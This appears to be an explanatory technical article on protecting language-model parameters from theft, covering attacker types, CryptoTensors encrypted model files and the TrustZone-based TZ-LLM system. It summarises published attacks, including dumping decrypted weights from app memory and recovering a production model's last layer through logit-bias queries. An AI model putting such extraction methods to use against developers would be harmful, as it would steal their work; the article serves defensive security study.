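# Protecting a language model's parameters from theft while it runs, and combining that with encrypted distribution

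## What it means to steal a model's parameters, and when it can happen

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a comparatively small program that combines them with an input to produce text. Training sets the parameters' values, and is expensive because it takes data, computing time and engineers' work. The program and the architecture (the number, size and order of the model's layers) are often public or easy to guess, so whoever copies the parameters can run the model, retrain it or sell it. A model file stores the parameters in tensors, which are named arrays of numbers, such as a weight matrix. Inference means running the trained model on an input to get an answer.

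Many developers of commercial models keep the parameters on their own servers and let customers query the models through an API, which takes in text and returns text. Some customers want the model on their own machines instead, because their data must stay on site or they need the model to work without a network connection. *TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a move from black-box access, where the user sees only the answers, to white-box access, where the user's machine holds the architecture and all the parameters.

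### From the developer's server to the customer's chip

A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits (one byte) each, makes a file of about 8 GB. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives this figure for the 8-bit version of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. The paper puts the memory of ordinary smartphones at 24 GB or less, so a model of this size fits on a good phone, but not comfortably.

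The file is in transit while the customer downloads it from the developer's server over the internet. Once it is stored on the customer's disk, or in a phone's flash storage, it is at rest. When somebody starts the model, a program reads the 8 GB from storage into main memory, and an accelerator (a GPU in a server, an NPU in a phone) does most of the computation. A server GPU usually has its own memory, so the parameters cross a connection inside the machine and a second copy is stored there. The model is now in use. To produce each token (a word or word fragment), a model of this ordinary kind multiplies by nearly all of its parameters, so they stay in memory for as long as it is answering, which on a server may be months.

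Encryption protects a model well in the first two of these states. It scrambles the file with a key, a short secret number, and without the key a copy is useless. CryptoTensors, a format described in the next section, does this for the tensors in a model file. But an accelerator cannot do useful arithmetic on numbers scrambled in the ordinary way, so some program on the machine has to hold the key and restore the plaintext (the unencrypted numbers) before inference starts. The survey *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"; Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a whole class of attacks that rely on a plaintext copy ending up in memory, however many times the developer has encrypted the model.

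Runtime protection is meant to keep the decrypted parameters from being stolen while the model runs. The best-known tool for this is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor whose memory and code the machine's owner and operating system cannot read or change. The rest of the machine, usually including the operating system and the accelerator, is called the untrusted side. A remote developer needs a way to verify that the TEE is really there, so the hardware provides attestation, a signed statement about which code is running in which protected environment. A server called a key broker can check that statement before it releases the decryption key. The hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold are called the trusted computing base.

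### Four attackers

The weakest attacker has only the model file, taken from a stolen disk, a leaked download or an app package in a public store. That is enough to steal the parameters if the file is in plaintext. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI models on phones, describes tools that unpack an Android app and find the model by its file extension. If the developer has encrypted the file and kept the key elsewhere, this attacker has 8 GB of data they can't read.

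A device owner with full control of the operating system can read the memory of any ordinary program, attach debugging tools to it and replace drivers. This person may well be a paying customer. Huang and colleagues rate such attacks as practical when attackers run the model on their own device, set up for the purpose, and as much more demanding against somebody else's running device. An intruder who breaks into the kernel, the core of the operating system, gains the same access. *FlexServe* (2026), which presents a system for running language models on phones, names the theft of weights during inference as one result of such a break-in.

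Another possible attacker is a tenant of a shared server, who rents time on the same physical machine and has no rights over anyone else's files or memory. This attacker depends on data left in memory and on side effects of other users' computation. *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2016) describes recovering images from data left in GPU memory, and cites an earlier study that found leaks on GPUs in the cloud. Side effects have so far revealed less. Among the attacks that Nayan and colleagues tabulate, those that observed a shared processor cache or the switching between users of one GPU recovered a model's architecture but not its weights.

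An attacker with physical access can open the case, put probes on the wiring and measure power use or electromagnetic emissions. The same table lists more serious attacks of this kind. One recovered a whole model from traffic on the PCIe bus, which connects the processor and GPU, and others recovered weights from emissions. Some TEEs offer little protection against such an attacker. Wang and colleagues leave physical attacks on memory out of their threat model because TrustZone, the TEE in most phones, does not encrypt the data it keeps in memory.

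| Attacker | File on disk | Main memory | Accelerator | Inside a TEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with only the file | Yes | No | No | No |
| Owner controlling the operating system | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, if the TEE works as designed |
| Other tenant of a server | No | Indirect traces | Indirect traces, and leftovers if nobody clears them | Indirect traces at most |
| Person with physical access | Yes | Yes, unless the hardware encrypts it | Often, through the bus | Depends on whether the TEE encrypts its memory |

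### Copying the parameters and copying the behaviour

People use "model stealing" for quite different things, and the protections in the following sections address only some of them.

The most direct way to steal the parameters is a memory dump. The attacker waits until the program has decrypted the model, then saves the program's memory to a file. The file contains an exact copy of the parameters, which will run on any suitable machine without the developer's key. Both the device owner and an intruder with kernel access can do this, and runtime protection exists to prevent it.

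A stranger case came in 2024, when Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered real parameters from commercial models without touching the machines they ran on. Their method exploits the shape of the last layer. A language model turns its input *p* into a list of *h* numbers, the hidden state *g(p)*, and multiplies that by a matrix *W* to get one score, or logit, for each of the *l* tokens in its vocabulary:

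*z = W · g(p)*, where *W* has *l* rows and *h* columns, and *h* is much smaller than *l*.

Every list of scores *z* has *l* entries, but each list is a weighted sum of the same *h* columns of *W*. Once someone has collected the scores for more than *h* different prompts, each new list is a weighted sum of earlier ones. The number of independent lists is *h*, the width of the model. A standard decomposition of the collected scores then gives *W · G*, where *G* is an unknown *h*-by-*h* matrix. Some ambiguity of this sort is unavoidable, since changes to the earlier layers could offset a change in *W* and leave every answer the same.

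No commercial API that the team knew of returned all the scores, but some returned the top five probabilities and let users add a bias to chosen tokens. Users could therefore lift any token into the top five and read its score. The team extracted the last layers of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 in total, which showed that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. For two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, the team measured only the width, which they kept secret at OpenAI's request. They estimated that extracting the full matrix would cost $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other.

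In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, which has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, the last matrix holds about 131 million numbers, just under 2% of the total. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it beyond one layer. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, argues that deeper layers are hard to recover because a model's outputs do not fully determine their parameters. In a toy model of width 64, 1,792 of the 2,048 numbers in one matrix below the last layer could change without altering any output, so no number of queries could have revealed them. Much of that freedom arose because the toy's inputs varied in only 8 of 64 possible directions, and Khilar leaves a proof for realistic models open. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini and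 several OpenAI models still expose the top 20 scores. The 2024 method needs more than *h* scores for each prompt, so 20 are not enough unless the user can also bring other tokens into the top 20.

The remaining case involves no original parameters at all. An attacker sends the model many questions, records the answers and trains another model on them. *JudgeStealer* (2026) calls this functionality extraction, as against the extraction of parameters or architecture, and cites an attack that distilled ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo's behaviour on a particular task into a smaller model. The product is a surrogate model: it matches the victim's performance, usually in some limited field, with different numbers inside and perhaps a different architecture. (Attackers can also start a surrogate from weights that a developer has disguised rather than hidden, which a later section takes up.)

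Neither file encryption nor memory protection stops the last-layer attack or imitation, because both attacks use the answers the customer pays for. Li and colleagues therefore aim to limit the device's owner to black-box access, which is what an API customer has. An API provider can resist these attacks further, for example by limiting the number of queries or using software to look for suspicious patterns in them, though Carlini and colleagues note that attackers often get around such detectors. When the model runs on the customer's machine, the developer may never see the queries.

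### What developers do in practice

The best evidence on how developers protect the models they distribute comes from phone apps, because researchers can download apps in bulk and open them. According to Nayan and colleagues, Xu and others did the first such study in 2019, when they searched 16,500 Google Play apps and extracted 211 models. Developers had encrypted 19.2% of those models.

A year later, a larger study, *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020), collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) stored their models in plaintext in the app package. The share of such apps that encrypted their models was 26% on Google Play and 66% on the Chinese store 360 Mobile Assistant. The team identified encrypted files by ruling out compressed ones and then measuring how random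 the contents of the rest looked.

They then tried to extract the encrypted models, using a common debugging tool on their own phone. Of 82 apps, they triggered the machine-learning feature in 29, and in 18 of those they copied the decrypted model from memory (62%, although the paper reports 66%). They usually found it intact in a block of memory that the app was about to free. One loan app had encrypted each of its models and then encrypted them again as a bundle, but the plaintext still appeared in memory. Because developers buy models from the same few suppliers, the 18 successes exposed models in 347 apps.

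The 62% figure can't be generalised to all apps, because the sample is small and the team chose the Chinese apps partly for the popularity of their models. It may well understate what a determined person could do, because the tool was deliberately simple. *NeuroDeX* (2025) reports that a later tool, DeMistify, could run 82.73% of the models it took from apps. Huang and colleagues, however, consider theft from phones far from trivial where developers use their own encryption and file formats, because a thief who reaches a model must still rebuild one that works. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, reviewed 71 works from 2019 to 2025 and found that about half of the proposed defences dealt with theft of intellectual property, compared with a quarter of the attack papers.

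In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (November 2026), Agyemang, Asante and colleagues gathered 1,137 model files and bundles from Apple's system images and from two devices, and found readable parameters in 368. These are small models built into the operating system for tasks such as sorting text messages or predicting when a battery will finish charging. Many appear more than once because Apple ships the same model on several platforms. The other 769 are not necessarily encrypted, since the team recognised no encryption in any of the storage formats they examined. They tested for plaintext by checking whether a sample of the stored data looked like ordinary decimal numbers. Of the 281 blocks of data that passed, 43 did so on samples in which every value was the same, which is weak evidence of plaintext.

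None of these counts covers a model like the 8 GB one above. The largest extracted model that Sun and colleagues list was 20 MB, one four-hundredth of the size. A bigger model takes longer to copy, but it also stays in memory longer and is worth more to a thief.

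## Encrypting the model file for distribution

Any standard encryption tool can encrypt an 8 GB model file, but inference programs need to look up individual tensors, which they can't find in a file encrypted as a whole. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li et al., 2025) proposes a format that encrypts the tensors and still lets programs find them. Researchers at Huawei and two Chinese universities published it in December 2025 as an extension of Safetensors, one of the most common formats for distributing language models.

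### The Safetensors layout

Hugging Face, which hosts a large public collection of models, designed the Safetensors file format to replace pickle, the older format of the machine-learning library PyTorch. Loading a pickle file from a stranger may run code the stranger put in it. According to PyTorch's web page *Safetensors*, this cannot happen with a Safetensors file, which holds only a text header and raw data.

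Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* documents the format's exact layout. The first 8 bytes give the length of the header, which follows in JSON, a plain-text notation for names and values. For each tensor, the header lists a name, a number type, a shape and two offsets that mark where the tensor's bytes begin and end. The rest of the file, the body, contains the raw bytes of all the tensors, packed without gaps.

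Take a matrix with 151,936 rows and 1,024 columns, which Zhu and colleagues use for their detailed timings. At two bytes per number it occupies

151,936 × 1,024 × 2 = 311,164,928 bytes,

or about 300 MiB (a MiB is 2²⁰ bytes, slightly more than a million). If it comes first in the body, its offsets are 0 and 311,164,928. A program that needs only this matrix reads the header, jumps to the right place and reads that many bytes. Programmers call this lazy loading. Hugging Face's *Safetensors*, the user guide, shows how to read even a slice of a tensor, which helps when several GPUs share a model and each needs only its own part. With BLOOM, a large open model from 2022, the change from ordinary PyTorch files to Safetensors cut loading on eight GPUs from ten minutes to 45 seconds, according to Hugging Face.

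Encrypting the whole file would make the header unreadable, so a program would have to decrypt the entire model before it could find one matrix. Zhu and colleagues therefore leave the header readable and encrypt each tensor in the body separately. Anyone who has the file can still read the tensors' names and shapes and work out most of the architecture from them, but for many models the architecture is already public.

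### Keys for the tensors, and a key for the keys

CryptoTensors generates a new random key for every tensor it encrypts. The tests used AES-GCM, a standard cipher, with 256-bit keys. Besides the key, the cipher needs an initialization vector, a number that must never be used twice with the same key. It produces a ciphertext exactly as long as the original data, plus a short authentication tag. When the loader decrypts the tensor, it recomputes the tag, and a mismatch means someone has changed the data or the key is wrong.

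The tensor keys also have to reach the customer somehow. CryptoTensors encrypts, or "wraps", each of them with a single master key and puts the wrapped keys in the file. For a tensor *T* with its own key *k*, and a master key *M*, the two steps are:

*(C, t) = Encrypt(k, iv, T)*

*(w, t′) = Encrypt(M, iv′, k)*

Here *C* is the encrypted tensor, *w* is the wrapped key, *t* and *t′* are the tags, and *iv* and *iv′* are the initialization vectors. *C* goes in the body of the file, everything else on the list goes in the header, and only *M* has to be sent separately.

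The two levels of keys let a loader decrypt one tensor without decrypting the others. They also let a developer change the master key by rewriting some kilobytes of header, without changing the gigabytes of ciphertext, because the master key encrypts only the tensor keys. The public software library CryptoTensors, an implementation of the paper's design, has functions for re-encrypting the tensor keys of an existing file. A developer could in principle give every customer a different master key for the same encrypted body, but all the customers would then have the same tensor keys.

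Storing the tags in the header keeps the encrypted file compatible with Safetensors, because each encrypted tensor occupies the same bytes as the plain one. Adding a tag to the end of each tensor would shift every later tensor by a few bytes, and the lengths in the file would no longer match the shapes in the header. The tags make the header longer, but the offsets don't change because Safetensors counts them from the start of the body. An ordinary Safetensors program can open an encrypted file, though the numbers it reads are noise.

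CryptoTensors stores its additions in a part of the header that Safetensors sets aside for free text:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `__crypto_keys__` | Names and addresses of the master key and the signing key, but no secret keys |
| `__encryption__` | For each encrypted tensor, the wrapped key, both tags and both initialization vectors |
| `__policy__` | Conditions for using the model, some for the loader and some for the key broker |
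| `__signature__` | A digital signature over the rest of the header |

This adds about a quarter of a kilobyte per tensor. The largest model tested has 707 tensors and roughly 61 GiB of parameters, and its file grew by 178 KB.

The developer signs the header with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The signed header includes the tags, and each tag depends on every byte of its tensor, so the signature also protects the encrypted tensors against tampering. A customer who holds the master key could alter a tensor and compute a valid new tag for it, but could not sign the new header. The check works only if the loader has the right public key. The header contains the address of that key, but a forger could replace the address too, so the loader needs an independent way to verify the key, such as a certificate chain, which the format has room for.

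The policies are conditions written in Rego, a language for access rules. The loader evaluates the local policy on the customer's machine, and the key broker evaluates the remote policy before it releases the master key. A policy might require a particular device identifier or an attestation report. A later section explains how a broker checks an attestation report.

The local policy is much weaker than the remote one. The loader that enforces it is ordinary software on the customer's machine, so an owner who controls the operating system can replace it with a version that skips the policy. The remote policy relies on a broker that runs elsewhere and can withhold the key. Zhu and colleagues describe the exchange with a broker but leave the details of a complete system to future work, so their measurements provide evidence about the file format but little about the licensing scheme.

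### One tensor from saving to loading

Suppose the 300 MiB matrix belongs to a model that a company wants to sell. The company's engineer calls the library's save function and supplies a master key, a pair of signing keys, the policies and a list of the tensors to encrypt. The library copies the matrix into a new block of memory, generates a random key, encrypts the copy and wraps the key. It does the same for the other tensors on the list, then assembles and signs the header. It writes the encrypted matrix to the file where the plain matrix would have gone.

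The company can now put the encrypted file on a public website. At least one business, KoalaVault, has built a service on this. Its command-line tool, *Koava*, converts Safetensors files to CryptoTensors, uploads them to KoalaVault's platform and publishes them in a Hugging Face repository.

When the customer starts the model, the loader reads the header and looks for the `__crypto_keys__` field. If the field is missing, the loader treats the file as an ordinary Safetensors file. Otherwise, it fetches the public signing key and checks the signature. It then evaluates the local policy, which may require collecting facts about the machine.

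If the machine passes, the loader looks for the master key at its address, which may be a local file, a web server or a key broker. A remote server receives the header and the facts about the machine, independently verifies the signature, evaluates the remote policy and sends back the master key. The loader decrypts no parameters until it has this key.

Decryption begins when the inference program first requests the matrix. The loader copies the ciphertext into memory, unwraps the matrix's key, decrypts the matrix and passes the plaintext to PyTorch. It also keeps the plaintext for any later requests. In the tests, the first request for this matrix took 0.458 seconds and the second took 0.193 seconds.

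The inference program needs no changes, because the CryptoTensors library offers the same functions as Safetensors. For programs that expect a package named Safetensors, CryptoTensors provides a replacement with that name, which opens both plain and encrypted files.

### What the encryption costs

Zhu and colleagues tested the format on six of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. They encrypted every tensor and ran each benchmark 20 times. For the full test, they loaded the models into two widely used inference programs: Hugging Face's Transformers library and vLLM, which people mostly use to serve many requests at high speed. Each arrow in the table points from the figure for a plain Safetensors file to the figure for an encrypted one.

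| Model | Loading, Transformers (s) | Loading, vLLM (s) | Tokens per second, Transformers | Tokens per second, vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1.2 → 2.7 | 0.3 → 2.1 | 23.2 → 22.0 | 197.2 → 193.9 |
| 1.7B | 1.8 → 4.7 | 0.5 → 5.7 | 22.4 → 22.5 | 198.5 → 195.2 |
| 4B | 2.6 → 10.6 | 1.1 → 11.9 | 21.9 → 22.0 | 126.1 → 126.8 |
| 8B | 4.6 → 25.6 | 1.7 → 27.1 | 22.0 → 22.3 | 115.9 → 112.9 |
| 14B | 9.6 → 50.2 | 3.1 → 61.9 | 15.6 → 16.1 | 78.0 → 78.6 |
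| 32B | 21.2 → 107.7 | 7.6 → 111.9 | 10.3 → 10.4 | 43.1 → 42.9 |

For the 32B model, encryption made loading take about 5 times as long in Transformers and nearly 15 times as long in vLLM. (Zhu and colleagues give an average slowdown of about 8 times for vLLM, but the six pairs of figures average 13.) Generation speed changed by about 5% at most, because after loading the accelerator works on exactly the same plaintext numbers in both cases. The encrypted model was sometimes faster, which is presumably noise. The accelerator's memory use was also the same. The extra 100 seconds hardly matter to a company that starts a server once and leaves it running for weeks, but they matter more to a cloud service that starts new copies of a model whenever demand rises.

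Cryptography accounts for only a small part of the extra time. When Zhu and colleagues timed the 300 MiB matrix, loading it into PyTorch took 0.41 seconds. Copying the encrypted data took 45% of that, converting the result into a Python object took 41%, and decryption took 13.5%, or 0.055 seconds. At that rate, decrypting all 61 GiB of the 32B model would take about 12 seconds, but the measured increase in loading time with Transformers was 86 seconds. When saving the matrix, copying accounted for 78% of the added time and encryption for 22%. Saving the whole 32B model from PyTorch took 150 seconds instead of 77, but the developer does this only once per release.

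The copies also take up memory. While loading the matrix, the library holds the encrypted data, the decrypted data and another copy for Python, so a 300 MiB tensor briefly needs almost 900 MiB. In a test that loaded every tensor of the 32B model into main memory through PyTorch, peak memory use rose from about 60 GiB to 181 GiB.

The slowdowns may be smaller in practice. The test server kept its models on a 7,200 rpm hard disk. Such disks usually deliver a few hundred megabytes per second at best, so reading the 32B model's 61 GiB would take several minutes. The plain version loaded in 7.6 seconds in vLLM, so the operating system must have had the file in memory already, probably from an earlier run. On a first start from that disk, both versions would spend minutes waiting for data, and the relative slowdown from encryption would be much smaller.

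Version 0.2 of CryptoTensors now passes decrypted data to Python without an extra copy, which removes one of the two slow steps. It can also encrypt tensors in chunks of 2 MiB. The latest release is dated 2 March, according to the package's download page, CryptoTensors (2026). Anyone who installs the library now may therefore see shorter loading times than the paper reports.

### Encrypting only some of the tensors

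The developer chooses which tensors to encrypt, and the rest stay in plaintext. Zhu and colleagues tested this on the 8B model, which has 399 tensors, by encrypting a random selection and enlarging it step by step. Saving the model took about 5% longer than saving a plain file with 10% of the tensors encrypted, and 56% longer in PyTorch with all of them encrypted, so the added time grows roughly in proportion to the number of encrypted tensors. Peak memory during saving also rose nearly linearly, from 3% above that of the plain file to 45% above.

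The justification for encrypting only some tensors comes from research on shrinking models, which suggests that a small share of the parameters accounts for most of a model's ability. If a developer encrypts the right tensors, a thief should be left with little of value. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. It encrypted randomly selected tensors and measured time and memory, not whether a thief could use or repair what remained. Ten percent of the tensors is also not the same as ten percent of the parameters, because tensors range from short lists of a few thousand numbers to enormous matrices.

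The argument for encrypting only some tensors is much stronger for a company that has adapted an open model and changed only some of its tensors. The unchanged ones are already public, so encrypting them would protect nothing. This reasoning doesn't apply if the company's training has altered every tensor, even slightly.

Partial encryption has two further drawbacks. The plaintext tensors have no authentication tag, so the format, as Zhu and colleagues describe it, provides no way to detect changes to their values. Readable tensors may also help an attacker defeat a runtime defence, a risk discussed in a later section.

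The loader can also save time by decrypting only the tensors that a program requests. On the 8B model, loading time and memory use rose gradually with the number of tensors requested. The benefit is small for an ordinary language model on a single machine, because the loader eventually decrypts every tensor. Selective decryption is more useful when several machines each hold part of the model.

### Other encrypted formats

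Several widely used inference tools support encrypted models in some form, but most leave the work to the application. OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running models on its chips, has no encryption in its standard runtime and refers developers to third-party tools such as OpenSSL. The application decrypts the model into a temporary block of memory and passes that block to the runtime. In release notes updated in December, Intel (2025) announced an encrypted file format for language models and other generative models, meant to reduce the risk of theft during deployment. In OpenVINO's sample program for encrypted language models, the application still decrypts the files itself and loads the model from memory.

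Windows ML works in much the same way. In Microsoft's tutorial *Use encrypted models with Windows ML*, the app decrypts the whole file in memory and loads the model from there. Microsoft states that Windows ML has no encryption service of its own. The tutorial uses AES in CBC, an older mode that produces no authentication tag, so a developer who wants to detect tampering has to add a separate check.

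Unity's *Encrypt a model*, a guide for the game engine's Sentis library, describes how to encrypt a model's description and weights together as a single stream. Unlike CryptoTensors, this hides the architecture, but it leaves no readable header for locating individual tensors. The developer supplies the key, and a game that must work offline has to store it on the player's machine.

Tensorizer is the system most similar to CryptoTensors. CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, built it to load models quickly over a network, and vLLM's *Loading models with CoreWeave's Tensorizer* confirms that vLLM supports it, including its encryption. Tensorizer splits the weights into chunks of up to 2 MiB and encrypts each one separately, using a different cipher from the one in the CryptoTensors tests. Like CryptoTensors, it stores the authentication tags separately from the data, so the ciphertext is the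 same length as the plaintext. This lets Tensorizer decrypt each chunk in place, without allocating new memory.

Tensorizer is much faster than CryptoTensors. Its own guide, *Tensor Encryption*, gives a throughput of 31 GiB per second on about 26 processor cores. At that rate the 32B model would take around two seconds. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different machines, but it supports the finding that CryptoTensors spends most of its time copying.

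Tensorizer offers less protection against tampering than CryptoTensors. CoreWeave's *Tensorizer* page warns that the software doesn't encrypt or authenticate metadata, and doesn't protect against someone reordering chunks or cutting some off. Such an attacker could damage a model but would not learn its parameters. Tensorizer's encryption guide describes random keys and keys derived from a passphrase, and leaves users to store and share them. CryptoTensors adds the signed header, the policies and the link to a key broker.

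### An attacker without the key

Zhu and colleagues consider only the thief from the previous section who has the complete model file but not the keys. This thief can copy the file, inspect it and try to reverse-engineer it with any available tool. The researchers assume that a trustworthy key broker exists, and do not cover how to protect the broker or distribute the keys. The format should work well against this thief because it uses standard ciphers that nobody is known to have broken in normal use.

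CryptoTensors does not stop an owner who controls the operating system from copying the parameters, because the loader keeps decrypted tensors in ordinary memory for reuse. In the Transformers test, main memory peaked at 9.5 GiB for the 61 GiB model, so the parameters must have passed through it in portions. The complete copy was in the accelerator's memory, which such an owner can also read. CryptoTensors would not have prevented Sun and colleagues from copying models from the memory of phone apps. OpenVINO's developers write in a blog post that their own example also protects the model only on disk.

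The keys are also exposed, because the broker sends the master key to the loader, which has to hold it in memory to unwrap the tensor keys. An owner who copies the master key from memory can decrypt the file at any time, on any machine, without the broker. Changing the master key afterwards does not prevent this, because the owner still has the old file.

An authorised customer may not need to search the memory, because the inference program receives the parameters as ordinary PyTorch tensors, and the library's save function writes an unencrypted Safetensors file if the caller supplies no encryption settings. Any code that can load the model can therefore also save an unencrypted copy, unless something else on the machine prevents it.

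## Running the whole model inside a phone's protected environment

TrustZone, the TEE in most phones, can stop the phone's owner from copying a decrypted model out of memory. The simplest approach is to put the parameters, the program that runs them and the decryption key all inside TrustZone. But Arm, whose processor designs are used in nearly all phones, created TrustZone for small programs that need a few megabytes, and a language model needs gigabytes.

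### How TrustZone divides a phone

With TrustZone, a processor core is always in either a secure or a non-secure state. The phone's ordinary operating system, such as Android, runs in the non-secure state along with its apps. A much smaller operating system and a few trusted applications run in the secure state and make up the TEE. Arm's developer guide *Learn the architecture* (2020) explains how a core switches between states. The ordinary operating system executes a special instruction that passes control to a program called the secure monitor. The monitor saves the contents of the core's registers (its working storage), switches the state, loads the TEE's saved register contents and lets the TEE continue.

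Memory is divided the same way. Every memory request carries a mark, which works like an extra digit of the address, showing whether the request is for secure or non-secure memory. Software in the secure state can use both kinds of memory, but software in the non-secure state can make only non-secure requests. A controller in front of the memory chips holds a list of protected regions and blocks non-secure requests for them. Only secure software can edit the list. Most devices and their interrupts (the signals that tell the processor a job has finished) also belong to one side or the other.

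This arrangement works well for the jobs Arm had in mind, such as managing cryptographic keys. It works less well for an 8 GB model, partly because the controller can protect only a few regions, and each must be one continuous block of physical memory. (Wang and colleagues count eight regions, while Arm's guide lists nine. The chip maker Microchip describes such a controller as having one default region and up to eight more that software can set.) After a phone has been on for a while, its free memory is scattered in small pieces, so manufacturers usually reserve the TEE's memory when the phone starts.

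*ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that phones usually reserve 10 to 32 MB of memory for the trusted execution environment (TEE). Reserving 8 GB instead would leave much less memory for everything else on the phone. In a test for *FlexServe* on a board with 16 GB of memory, a database running outside the TEE slowed from 1,546 to 883 transactions per second when 8 GB was reserved for the TEE.

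The NPU is the other problem. Manufacturers assign it to the untrusted side, where apps use it to recognise objects or retouch photos, so a model inside the TEE has only the ordinary processor cores. (Partitioned execution, which a later section covers, gets around this by giving the untrusted accelerator disguised parameters.)

### What a plain version costs

TZ-LLM, which Wang and colleagues built at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and presented at the EuroSys conference in 2026, keeps the whole model in the TEE and still uses the NPU. The team first measured a plain version for comparison. For each request, it borrows memory from the untrusted side, loads the encrypted model, computes on the processor cores and gives the memory back. With Llama-3-8B at 8 bits per parameter, it needed 11.6 seconds before it could start on the prompt:

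| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Start the inference program | 0.06 |
| Read the model's description | 0.45 |
| Set up the tokenizer, which turns text into tokens | 1.80 |
| Allocate working memory for intermediate results | 0.17 |
| Allocate 8 GB of unbroken memory for the parameters | 4.18 |
| Read the parameters from flash storage | 4.05 |
| Decrypt them | 0.89 |
| Total | 11.60 |

Decryption accounts for less than 8% of this. Allocation takes more than four times as long, because Linux lets other programs use the reserved stretch of memory until the TEE needs it. To clear the stretch, the kernel has to copy each occupied page (a small block of memory) elsewhere and update the maps that point to it. The 4.18 seconds is for a device whose memory is nearly full, and allocation is much quicker on an idle one.

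These 11.6 seconds of start-up were a small part of the wait, because processing a 512-token prompt on the processor cores took another 164.6 seconds. The board's NPU is 12.5 times as fast at this, which would cut the processing time to about 13 seconds. The start-up would then nearly double the wait, so there is little point in reducing one delay without the other.

### Fetching parameters in the order of use

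TZ-LLM hides most of the start-up time behind the computation. This is possible because an ordinary language model uses its parameters in the same order for every prompt. The first layer needs only the first layer's parameters, so the computation can begin while the rest of the model is still on the flash storage. Wang and colleagues call the method pipelined restoration. Each group of parameters goes through four steps:

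1. The TEE asks Linux for more memory next to what it already has. The TEE's operating system checks the address it gets back, since a hostile kernel could return any address it liked.
2. Linux reads the encrypted parameters from flash straight into the new memory, which is still unprotected.
3. The TEE extends its protected region over the new memory, which locks Linux out, and only then decrypts the parameters. It also compares the contents with a checksum, in case Linux supplied a forged file.
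4. The model computes with these parameters while later groups go through the first three steps.

Reading the file into unprotected memory avoids an extra copy. It reveals nothing new to Linux, which controls the flash storage and could already read the same ciphertext there. This depends on the developer having encrypted the file.

The processor cores are the bottleneck because they have to move pages, decrypt parameters and run the computations that the NPU doesn't, such as attention, the step in which a model relates tokens to one another. In TZ-LLM, the cores run any computation that is ready and otherwise prepare the parameters that the model will need soonest. TZ-LLM also splits allocation and decryption into small pieces so an urgent computation can interrupt them. In tests with a fifth of the parameters already in memory, the time to the first token was within about 10% of the shortest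 that any schedule could achieve.

After answering a request, the TEE can keep the parameters of the earliest layers in memory for the next one, since it can load the later layers while the early ones compute. When Linux runs short of memory, the TEE erases parameters from the end of the region and returns that space, so the remaining memory stays contiguous. To avoid the 2.3 seconds of program start-up, TZ-LLM saves an encrypted snapshot of the inference program once it is ready and restores the snapshot for each request.

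The method works less well for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. TZ-LLM can't predict which ones, so it loads them all.

### Sharing the NPU

An operating system controls an NPU through a driver. Wang and colleagues found two problems with sharing the NPU by installing a second driver in the TEE and passing the device back and forth. First, each handover took 32 milliseconds because the driver taking over had to set up the NPU from scratch, and generating a single token involves many separate NPU jobs. Second, the driver for their NPU and the parts of Linux it relies on come to more than 60,000 lines of code, all of which would join the trusted computing base, where any bug might expose the model.

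Most of that code manages power, clock speed and the queue of waiting jobs, and never handles the parameters. To run one job, a driver has to prepare the job's commands and data in memory, start the NPU and respond to the interrupt when the job is done. TZ-LLM moves these three tasks into a driver of about 1,000 lines inside the TEE and leaves the rest to the original driver in Linux.

When the model needs a matrix multiplication, the TEE driver prepares the job in protected memory and sends Linux an empty "shadow" job, which waits in the same queue as jobs from ordinary apps. When the shadow job's turn comes, the Linux driver hands over the NPU. The TEE driver blocks Linux from the NPU's controls and redirects its interrupts, waits for any running job to finish, and then gives the NPU access to the protected memory. If it gave access earlier, a job that Linux had already started could copy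 the parameters out. The TEE driver then runs the real job, returns the NPU to Linux and reports the shadow job as complete.

Linux still schedules each job, so a compromised kernel could try to repeat or reorder jobs. The TEE driver therefore numbers its jobs and rejects any that come out of sequence. The kernel can still delay the model indefinitely, but that doesn't reveal any parameters.

### How fast it is

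Wang and colleagues tested TZ-LLM on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a small development board with 16 GB of memory, a solid-state drive and a Rockchip processor that includes an NPU. The board ran OpenHarmony, an open-source relative of Huawei's phone operating system, and llama.cpp, a popular inference program. The four models were TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters, 1.0 GB), Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-3 and Llama-3-8B (7.9 GB). The prompts came from three collections: conversations, chats to summarise, and instructions for operating a phone's apps. A separate program filled much of the memory to make allocation as slow as on a busy phone.

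| TZ-LLM compared with | Time to first token | Speed of generation |
|---|---|---|
| The plain TEE version | 76.1 to 90.9% less | 0.9 to 23.2% faster |
| An unprotected model, loaded from storage for each request | 5.2 to 28.3% more | 1.3 to 4.9% slower |

The first comparison makes TZ-LLM look better than it should, because the plain version runs without the NPU. In a related test, the NPU alone cut the time to the first token by up to 87.2%. The second row is a fairer measure of how much the protection slows the model, since the unprotected model also used the NPU and loaded its parameters while computing.

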